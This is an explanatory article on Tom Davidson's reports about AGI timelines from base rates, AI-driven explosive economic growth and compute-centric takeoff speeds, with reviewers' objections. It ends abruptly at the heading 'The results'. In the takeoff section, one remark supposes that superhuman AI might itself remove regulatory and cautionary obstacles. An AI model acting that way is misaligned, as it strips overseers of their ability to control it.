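# Tom Davidson's reports on AI timelines, explosive growth and takeoff speeds

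## Davidson's role, and the chance of AGI judged from historical base rates

Tom Davidson is a researcher who studies how soon artificial intelligence might match human abilities, and how that would affect the economy and political power. Between 2021 and 2023 he wrote three reports for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In the first, he estimates when human-level AI might arrive. In the second, he asks whether such AI could make the world economy grow many times faster, and in the third, he simulates how quickly AI would go from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it.

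Davidson has a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford. According to Forethought's page *Tom Davidson*, he was a Senior Research Fellow at Open Philanthropy. He then worked as a research scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. He is now a Senior Research Fellow at Forethought, a research organisation, where his listed articles begin in March 2025. In *About me*, he also mentions a seat on the board of Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI.

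Open Philanthropy wanted forecasts because reducing the risks of advanced AI was one of its main areas of work. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years above 10%, which is why Davidson's first report takes 2036 as its target year. The staff tried several approaches. Ajeya Cotra's draft report, "Bio Anchors", estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, and then estimates when that much will be affordable. David Roodman fitted a growth model to the long history of world output. Davidson based his forecast on the record of other ambitious research projects.

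In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one or more computer programs that can match any human at virtually every cognitive task, without costing more than the human would. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. An order of magnitude is a factor of 10, so four orders of magnitude are a factor of 10,000.

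In the report, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much compute the field has, and that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asks how likely this person, in 2021, should think it is that AGI will be developed.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. For AGI, each trial is a year instead of a day, and every year so far has been a failure. After n failures in a row, the weight on each value of p is multiplied by (1 − p)^n, so high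 values lose nearly all of their weight. The weighted average of p is then 1/(n + 2), which is the chance of success in the next year. This equals the share of successes in a record that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the n real failures.

By the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year, and 65/66 for another failure. The chance of 16 further failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

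The formula gives implausible results for the start of the field. With n = 0 it gives 1/2, so the founders should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Nobody who knows how ambitious research usually goes would accept that. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial, and is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. Sixty-four failures greatly reduce the initial estimate, but they are the calculation's only reason for doubt, and a sensible forecaster would have had another before research began.

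### Choosing the inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's method and turned its hidden assumptions into four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance one would have given the first year of research before seeing any result. The number of virtual successes sets how stubbornly one holds to that starting view. The other two are the date from which failures count and the definition of a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

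1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1.

Two of these inputs matter little. Davidson chose v by asking which revisions seem reasonable. After 50 years of failure, someone who started at 1/100 would drop to 1/600 with v = 0.1, which seems far too much, and only to 1/105 with v = 10, which seems too little. He mostly uses v = 1, which gives 1/150. The other input is the start date, which could be as early as 5000 BC, since one could argue that people have tried to automate their work since then. Starting that early lowered his central figure only from 4.2% to 3.1% when he weighted each year by its technological progress. Progress was slow for most of that time, so the whole period before 1956 amounted to about 139 modern years. Counting every year equally would leave almost no chance of AGI by 2036.

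The first-trial probability is another matter. Davidson drew on four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparable cases | First-trial probability they suggest | Davidson's view of their relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
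| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the top row he listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out failures and so overstates the success rate, his cautious estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. The second row is based on only two events, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The third row checks the reasoning by applying it to everything scientists are trying to build, where it should not predict far more breakthroughs than actually occur.

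Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak. With one virtual success, this makes the chance of AGI in 2021 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability.

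The 64 failures have little effect on the estimate. Had the field started only in 2020, the same settings would give about 5%. The first-trial probability matters more, since varying it across Davidson's range moves the estimate from 1.5% to 9%. Davidson uses this to reply to people who say that decades of failure make AGI soon very unlikely. Within this framework, anyone whose estimate for 2036 is well under 5% must have thought before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

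### Counting researchers and compute

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He justified using a percentage with a standard model from growth economics, in which the rate of technological progress depends on the number of researchers and the current level of technology. In that model, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. If each of these technological advances is equally likely to produce AGI, then each 1% increase in research is also equally likely to produce it.

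He then compared AI's growth with that of an ordinary field. For the ordinary field he used 4.3% a year, the rate at which the number of researchers in the United States grew between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown at about that rate for twenty years. A year of 11% growth contains roughly two and a half times as many 1% steps as a year of 4.3% growth, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The same formula then gives 1 − 458/498, or 8%. Faster growth increases both the past failures and the coming attempts, but with a starting chance as low as 1/300, the coming attempts matter more.

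The third definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert from research to compute, Davidson used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is between five and six doublings, in a period when total AI research roughly doubled once, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He assumed the price of compute would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the most expensive training run would by then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. The two ends of that range give 7% and 13%.

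His central figure for compute is higher, at 15%, because he averaged in versions of the calculation based on biological comparisons. In one, he assumed an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he put at 10^24 FLOP. Another uses Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for the whole of evolution, and starts counting failures only when a training run has used enough compute to run a brain for two weeks. AI had passed that mark only recently, so there are few failures to count. Davidson admitted that this departs somewhat from the spirit of the report. It also means that the 15% is not fully independent of Bio Anchors, although the report was meant to provide a separate line of evidence.

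To combine the definitions, Davidson gave each a starting weight, reserved some weight for AGI being impossible, and then adjusted all the weights to reflect that no one had yet developed AGI. For example, if two definitions started with equal weight, and one implied a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 while the other implied 25%, the first would end up with twice the weight of the second.

| | Low | Central | High |
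|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
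| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns combine several cautious or several bold inputs, so Davidson regards them as fairly extreme. They still show only the range of his own judgement. In his shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he concedes that other authors would have judged differently and reached somewhat different numbers.

### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

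Many readers object to the idea that AGI had the same underlying chance of appearing in 1957 as in 2020. When Epoch AI's guide appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one commenter called the model worthless and denied that a "first trial" could have a sensible probability. The commenter argued that inventions have essentially no chance until their prerequisites are in place, and then quickly become almost inevitable. Another commenter cited Edison, who tried thousands of plant fibres for his light bulb, any of which might have worked. The first replied that thousands of ancient Greeks working for centuries would not have produced a bulb, and that Edison's experiments came at the very end of a long development. The historical point seems right, but it leaves open whether the forecast for 2036 would change.

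Davidson answers in the report's Appendix 12 that one can drop the talk of trials. The inputs define a curve that gives, for each unit of effort, the probability that AGI arrives with that unit. With N = 300 and one virtual success, the probability for the nth year is 299/((298 + n)(299 + n)). One can judge that curve directly, as a statement about how much effort AGI might take, without considering how he derived it. He argues that other reasonable curves would change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided they reflect the same assumptions about how hard AGI looked at the start, how much failure should lower the estimate, and how fast the inputs will grow. He tried a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, keeping the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. Requiring two achievements raised the calendar-year figure from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring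 a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because AGI becomes less likely in the early years and, with the century's total fixed, more likely in later ones.

That answers the complaint about the shape of the curve, though Davidson does not call the argument watertight. It works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. In another appendix, he considers a forecaster who knows that three independent achievements have each eluded researchers for 64 years. If each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the generous figure from Laplace's rule, the chance of getting all three by then is 0.8%. So the commenter's prerequisites matter a great deal to anyone who thinks they can identify them, but the report sets aside the task of identifying them.

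Four academics reviewed the full report. Davidson returned to the objection about repeated trials in his reply to two of them, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He also credits them with the idea that one should use fewer virtual successes when the comparable cases differ more in difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson complained about the report's presentation. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which set out their assumptions at the start, with those that scatter them throughout and force readers to dig.

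The computer scientist Joe Halpern found the central estimate as reasonable as any other single number, but doubted that a single number should be used. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half, even though we know more about the first. Halpern would keep a set of weighted probabilities and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, not investing is worth 1 either way, and one of five equally weighted views holds that AGI is near. On average, investing is worth 3/5 and not investing is worth 1, so not investing is better. But the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone minimising the worst regret would invest. Davidson agreed that such rules deserved study, and said he had wanted to start with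 the simplest version.

### What has changed, and what the report leaves out

At least one of the 2021 assumptions was soon out of date. Davidson's cautious case assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million in 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. This moves the compute calculation from its 7% case towards its 13% case, though a fast early rise also means that some attempts the report placed later have already been made. The growth in researchers was uncertain from the start. Davidson's sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which in the central case gives a 3% to 11% chance of AGI by 2036.

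Davidson deliberately makes a larger omission by giving his isolated forecaster no information about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, what AI researchers expect, or how much progress is still needed. He counts this among the framework's weaknesses, since some people consider this evidence the most important. He made one allowance for it by calculating that, if one could tell in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The year 2025 has now passed without AGI as he defines it, so his 2021 inputs now support the 4.6% estimate.

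Davidson expected some of the evidence he had excluded to raise the probability of AGI and some to lower it. The limits of 2021's AI systems made AGI less likely in the next few years, while surveys of experts and Cotra's work both gave higher probabilities for the coming decades. Economic history could support either conclusion. Income per head in the United States had grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which is evidence against any sudden jump, but several models of long-run world output predict that growth will speed up this century. Davidson left that question for a separate report.

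## Whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asks how likely it is that gross world product will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which he calls explosive growth. Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year it would double in under three years.

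The question came from Cotra's work. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, and put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at about 80%. If economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, her 80% estimate would be far too high.

### Two records of growth

American income per person has grown steadily since 1870, by about 1.8% a year on average. Economists treat the United States as the frontier, the place with the most advanced technology and highest incomes, and most long-range forecasts extend its trend. In a survey that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018, no expert gave even a 10% chance that world income per person would grow by more than 6% a year on average until 2100. Davidson considers this the best evidence from conventional forecasting against explosive growth, although the researchers showed the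 experts only 20th-century data and did not ask about AI.

Over the longer record, growth has accelerated. Estimates suggest that growth of gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second took about 500. Roodman fitted a model to this history in which the growth rate is sY^B, apart from random shocks and a very small correction. Y is world output, and s and B are constants. His best fit has B = 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Output on such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case around 2047. The model's median for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

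Those dates can't be taken literally, because the fitted model implies that the economy should already have been growing by 7% in 2020. Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate, draws future changes at random from past ones, and gives recent data more weight. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 15% chance that it never comes. Early data matter too, since Roodman's median moves to 2171 if the series starts in 1600. Estimates from before 1500 are so rough that they can't rule out that growth was flat for thousands of years and then rose in a single step around the Industrial Revolution. Neither record settles the question without an explanation of why growth sped up.

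### Why growth accelerated, and why it stopped

Davidson's favoured explanation begins with a point that the economist Paul Romer emphasised in 1990. Many factories can use the same design at once, whereas each needs its own machines. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can copy every factory and double its output without any new ideas. If it doubles its technology as well, each factory produces more, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

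Increasing returns speed up growth only if the inputs increase when output does. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. Machines are accumulable because people can invest output in making more of them. For most of history, people were accumulable too, because more food allowed more children to survive. A larger population had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output supported an even larger population.

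Some independent evidence supports this. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But five cases is a small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had more plants and animals that could be domesticated.

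From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Rising output now raised average incomes instead of population, and growth in the most advanced economies soon stopped accelerating. Davidson thinks the fall in birth rates was probably the decisive cause, though he doesn't claim to have shown it. Another possible cause is that new ideas became harder to find, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented for the 20th century. But in the models Davidson examined, growth accelerates if population responds to output, even with the steeply diminishing returns to research that Bloom's group found, and stays steady if population doesn't respond, even with much better returns.

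### AI as an accumulable workforce

If AI systems could do every job, people could expand the workforce by spending output on more of them. A simple version of the argument needs only two equations. Let output be Y = A × L, where A is technology and L is the number of workers, human and artificial. Let the workforce grow through investment, so that dL/dt = sY. Dividing by L gives the growth rate of the workforce:

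(dL/dt) / L = sY/L = sA.

Here s is the share of output spent on AI workers divided by the price of one AI worker. Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year, an AI worker costs $100,000 to build, and the economy spends a fifth of its output on building them. The workforce then grows by 20% a year. If better technology doubles output per worker while the price stays the same, the workforce grows by 40% a year.

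Growth therefore accelerates as long as technology keeps improving, and a growing workforce includes more researchers to improve it. Research gets harder as technology advances, which slows the acceleration but does not stop it. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that the growth rate of technology (A) is proportional to research effort divided by A^3.1. If a fixed share of the workforce does research, each doubling of the workforce eventually raises technology, and so the workforce's growth rate, by about 18%.

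Real production also needs machines, buildings and land. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) uses laptops to explain why machines alone cannot sustain growth today. A billion excellent new laptops would make people more productive, but after ten billion, nobody would be left to use another. If the laptop maker could also build AI systems that do the work a person does with a laptop, that limit would disappear.

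In many growth models, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, a measure of how easily one can make up for a shortage of the other. If the number of workers is fixed, adding machines can raise output without limit when the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a ceiling when it is below 1. Davidson finds that explosive growth looks likely if the elasticity exceeds 1 in both research and the production of goods and services, and less certain if it exceeds 1 in only one of them.

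Davidson thinks AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year only if it sped up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technologies to use, though he does not think it would have to replace people perfectly.

### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson's main conclusion is that the probability of explosive growth this century is above 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI then leads to explosive growth. He considers the 10% a robust lower bound, and in Appendix G he gives a best guess of about 30%.

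For his best guess, Davidson first estimates the chance that AI will be able to do any job a top human could do remotely by 2080, which leaves two decades for growth to build up. He gives 70% of the weight to Cotra's method, which he reads as implying a 50% chance, 15% to expert surveys (45%) and 15% to his own base-rate report (15%). The weighted average is 44%, which he rounds to 45%. He then estimates an 80% chance that such AI would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which together give 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and allowing for a 2% chance of explosive growth in a world without such AI raises the estimate to 28%.

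These inputs are uncertain. Davidson writes that on another day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%, and his blog post about the report gives around 25%. He also says he did very little research on the 25% chance that a bottleneck gets in the way, the estimate his critics dispute most.

Davidson thinks stagnation is more likely than explosive growth, and puts its probability at about 40%. He defines stagnation as world income per person growing by less than 1.5% a year on average and never speeding up much. His reasoning uses the same theory of ideas. Over the last 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, but income has grown only at a steady rate. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so without AI to do the research, the number of researchers should grow more slowly and progress should slow too.

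### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

Davidson's report makes extensive use of a paper on AI and growth that the economist Benjamin Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones. Benjamin Jones also reviewed the report. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he praises its balance but thinks 30% growth very unlikely.

Jones objects to the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. The ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03% instead of 0.3%, the increase to 3% was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. Jones argues that history firmly shows only an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that this weakens his argument. He replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and that one can avoid absurd ratios by counting only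 growth rates that lasted through several doublings of the economy. This reply makes 30% growth harder to dismiss outright without giving a reason to expect it.

Jones then said that 25 years of growth at 30% a year would make people roughly 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is about 700), whereas Americans today have only about 100 times the income at which people starve. Davidson pointed out that this comparison understates past progress, because for most of history better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Jones conceded the point, but added that a century of such growth would multiply income 250 billion times. He found a burst of perhaps a decade more plausible.

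Replacing equipment would also take time. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and left little use for stables and coach drivers. Davidson suggested a kind of growth that he thought would need less construction, which was to raise everyone's consumption to the level of people who already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world income. Doing this over 18 years would mean 30% annual growth. Jones answered that poor countries catching up is a different kind of growth. Corruption, conflict and weak property rights have long prevented it, and he saw no explanation of how AI would remove them. Davidson replied that a shortage of skilled labour also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply it. His claim that this growth would need less construction is still hard to accept, since much of what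 very rich people buy is large houses and other people's time.

Jones and Davidson disagreed less about political obstacles. Jones expected doctors, lawyers, public-sector unions and the owners of outdated equipment to resist being replaced. Davidson agreed that this resistance could cause long delays, but argued that if one region allowed full automation, it would grow so fast that other regions would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

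The most fundamental objection is that bottlenecks could limit growth. As some things become cheap, people spend more of their income on those that remain hard to improve, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of per cent, because food became cheap. Computing power has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up the economy. Jones adds that even full automation might not help, because more self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would take new inventions, and inventing can itself depend on slow experiments. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build one.

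### How much difference a bottleneck makes

Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would instead quadruple, using what he understood to be a standard value of two thirds for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Suppose each half of the economy starts with an output of 1. With elasticity σ, total output is

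Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

X is what AI produces and Z is everything else. With an elasticity of substitution σ = 2/3, ρ is −1/2. As X goes to infinity, X^ρ goes to zero, which leaves Y = (½)^(−2) = 4. The same formula gives Jones's figure of 1.5 if σ is about 0.37. The disagreement can therefore come entirely from different assumptions about how easily people and firms can substitute what AI produces for everything else.

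| Share of tasks in which AI becomes infinitely productive | Final output, elasticity 2/3 | Final output, elasticity 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 3.9 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 15 times |

With Davidson's elasticity, automating half of all tasks could sustain growth of 30% a year for only about five years, by which time output would have risen fourfold. With the lower elasticity, that growth could last only about a year and a half, and output would rise 1.5-fold. Automating 90% of tasks would allow more than 17 years of such growth with Davidson's elasticity, but even 99% would allow only about ten with the lower one. These figures assume that output in the remaining tasks stays fixed, and would be higher if displaced workers moved into those tasks.

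Davidson answers the bottleneck objection by arguing that AI could move on to whatever remained scarce, for example by designing robots for construction or finding ways to extend life. That is plausible if AI can do research as well as people can, but the case for lasting explosive growth then depends on automating nearly everything.

Dietrich Vollrath, another economist who reviewed the report, focused on demand. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, and people want some of both. The first becomes cheap, its share of spending falls, and overall growth drops towards 10%. People might also use higher productivity to work less or to farm less land. Their lives would improve, but measured output might not grow at all. This is a serious objection to using growth to measure how much AI changes the world. It is a weaker objection to the claim that explosive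 growth could happen for a time, because spending shares take time to shift and AI might also raise productivity in the slower products.

### Later arguments about the models

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments again and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. This is higher than Davidson's 30%. They mistakenly describe his figure as an estimate for a world that already has the necessary AI. Their review is not fully independent of his, since Open Philanthropy funded it and Davidson gave them feedback.

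Erdil and Besiroglu add a calculation that needs no technological progress. At the hardware prices of the time, enough computation to match a human brain cost about $15,000. If software could use that computation as well as a brain does, and each AI worker were as productive as an average American, the workforce could expand fast enough for 30% growth as long as the economy saved at least 20% of its output. They consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles, though it would probably need lasting coordination between countries. They complain that many other objections include no estimate of how much a given bottleneck would slow growth.

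The savings rate, s in the equation above, could fall as A rises. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas discusses a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, so workers save less and the stock of machines shrinks. The owners of capital gain at first, but later generations end up poorer.

Samuel Hammond objects to the whole method. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he argues that explosive growth follows trivially once a model lets output buy unlimited workers. He calls such models notoriously sensitive because growth fades if returns are slightly below a threshold and output goes to infinity if they are slightly above it. He also doubts that increasing returns in one firm carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better the more it produces, but customers eventually want hamburgers,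 and ideas about pizza may not help make hamburgers. Hammond does expect AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles down again.

The criticism that the models are too sensitive is only partly fair. Davidson makes the same criticism of models that predict steady exponential growth, and the acceleration he describes can occur across a range of values. Erdil and Besiroglu find that it occurs whenever doubling both machines and AI workers, with technology fixed, raises output by at least about 60%. Simply copying every factory would raise it by 100%. Hammond makes a stronger point when he says that nobody has tested these models anywhere near the conditions they are supposed to describe. Davidson accepts this. He gives a 20% chance that AI has no tendency to cause explosive growth, and most of that reflects the chance that none of the models would apply.

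### Looking for early signs

Before the Industrial Revolution showed up in Britain's total output, manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Davidson therefore asked how early a similar sign of explosive growth would appear, in which sector, and whether the rapid growth of machine learning might be such a sign, but he had no firm answers.

The economist William Nordhaus had looked for signs of approaching explosive growth in American data on productivity, wages and investment. He found none in five of his seven tests, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Davidson concluded that explosive growth before 2040 was less likely, but hardly changed his view of the later decades. Nordhaus's data end in 2014, so they cannot show whether the signs have appeared since.

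Total output may be a poor early sign of explosive growth. As one participant notes in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2% a year. Rapid growth in AI sales would not be enough either, since small industries often grow fast and computing did so for decades. Capital's share of income would be more informative. In one of the models Davidson examined, growth starts to accelerate without limit once machines, including AI, earn about 75% of income in both production and research. Capital's share was about 40% in 2021 and had risen by only about 5% in 20 years. At that pace it would not reach 75% this century, so a much faster rise would be the kind of sign Davidson was looking for.

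## The 2023 simulation of the path from partial to full automation

Davidson's case for lasting explosive growth depends on AI taking over nearly every task, so it matters how long partial automation would last before that. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He designed a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model to estimate this number, and Epoch's staff programmed it and put it online so that anyone can change its inputs. The model's median result is about three years.

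A short takeoff would leave little time to notice warning signs or to do safety research on AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones. As Davidson writes in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, it would also give other companies and countries less time to catch up with the leader.

### What AI could do and what it does

Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. His cognitive tasks include everything the human brain does at work, so a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak counts. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could finish doing so within a year. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion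 a year. Davidson thought the AI of 2023 could automate less than 1% of tasks.

None of this requires anyone to use the AI. In the LessWrong discussion *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson said that if only a lack of trust stopped a lab from handing its research to AI, he would still count the AI as able to automate that research. He expects AI's effects on the world to lag behind its abilities because of regulation and caution, but superhuman AI might remove those obstacles itself, in which case most of the effects could come suddenly.

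### How much harder full automation is

Davidson measures difficulty in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth as much calculation as those of 2020 for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. He assumes that AGI could have been trained even with 2020 algorithms, given enough compute, and his best guess for the amount is 10^36 FLOP. The largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24. He guesses that AI at the 20% mark would need 10^32. The ratio between the two thresholds is the effective FLOP gap, which he puts at four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

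The evidence for that figure is weak. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, which makes the gap about five orders of magnitude.

Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap in training compute between partial and full automation. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would go with about 120 extra points, on what Davidson calls a heroic extrapolation. He thinks that would be enough to get from partial to full automation. A model ten times larger might need a hundred times the compute to train, which would make the gap about two orders of magnitude. But if AI can learn the easiest 20% of tasks from examples lasting ten seconds and needs examples lasting a month for the rest, the harder tasks could take more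 than 100,000 times as much training compute.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited reviewer objected to how Davidson combined these figures. Differences in brain size reflect only variation among people, but some kinds of work are also far easier for AI than others. The reviewer therefore treats the brain comparison as a lower limit on the gap, and also treats the spread in difficulty between language benchmarks, about four orders of magnitude, as a lower limit. When lower limits differ, one should use the highest rather than average them. The objection seems right, and it implies a slower takeoff than Davidson estimated.

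A wider gap also brings AGI sooner if the compute needed for AGI stays the same, because AI reaches the 20% mark earlier and has longer to help with research. This only holds if whatever widens the gap doesn't change the other inputs. For example, a shortage of data for the hardest tasks could both widen the gap and delay AGI.

### How fast the gap closes

The simulation tracks the largest training run in the world:

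effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson expects all three to grow faster after "wake up", when investors recognise what AI is worth. He assumes this happens when AI could automate 6% of tasks. To predict software progress, he fitted a growth model to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending went with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year after wake-up, software improves by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. The amount of compute a dollar buys and the world's spending on AI compute both double every three years at first.

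Together these rates add about a third of an order of magnitude a year, rising to 0.4 as hardware research builds up. Companies can also devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single training run, which raises the total to about 0.7 a year until that share reaches its limit. Davidson uses 0.5 as the average.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap of 4 orders of magnitude, crossed at 0.5 a year | 8 years |
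| Full model, with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automation added | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The full model gives 12 years instead of 8 because it includes bottlenecks that the simple division omits. Automation then has the largest effect.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI does just enough to keep pace, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does far more, output rises further until the human tasks hold it back, and the maximum is

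1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −1/2, which makes the exponent 3. This value of ρ corresponds to the elasticity of substitution of two thirds that he used in his exchange with Jones. In that exchange, automating half of all tasks could at most quadruple output, because the workers did not move to the remaining tasks. If they do move, the maximum increase doubles to eightfold.

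| Share of tasks AI automates | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Davidson applies the same reasoning to research. AI that automates half of the tasks in chip design or algorithm research initially at least doubles yearly progress in that field. Better chips and algorithms then increase the effective compute of the next training run, which produces AI that can automate more tasks. The supply of equipment limits the gains from automation. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise world output only sixfold. In software research, the limiting equipment is the compute for running experiments.

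### The results

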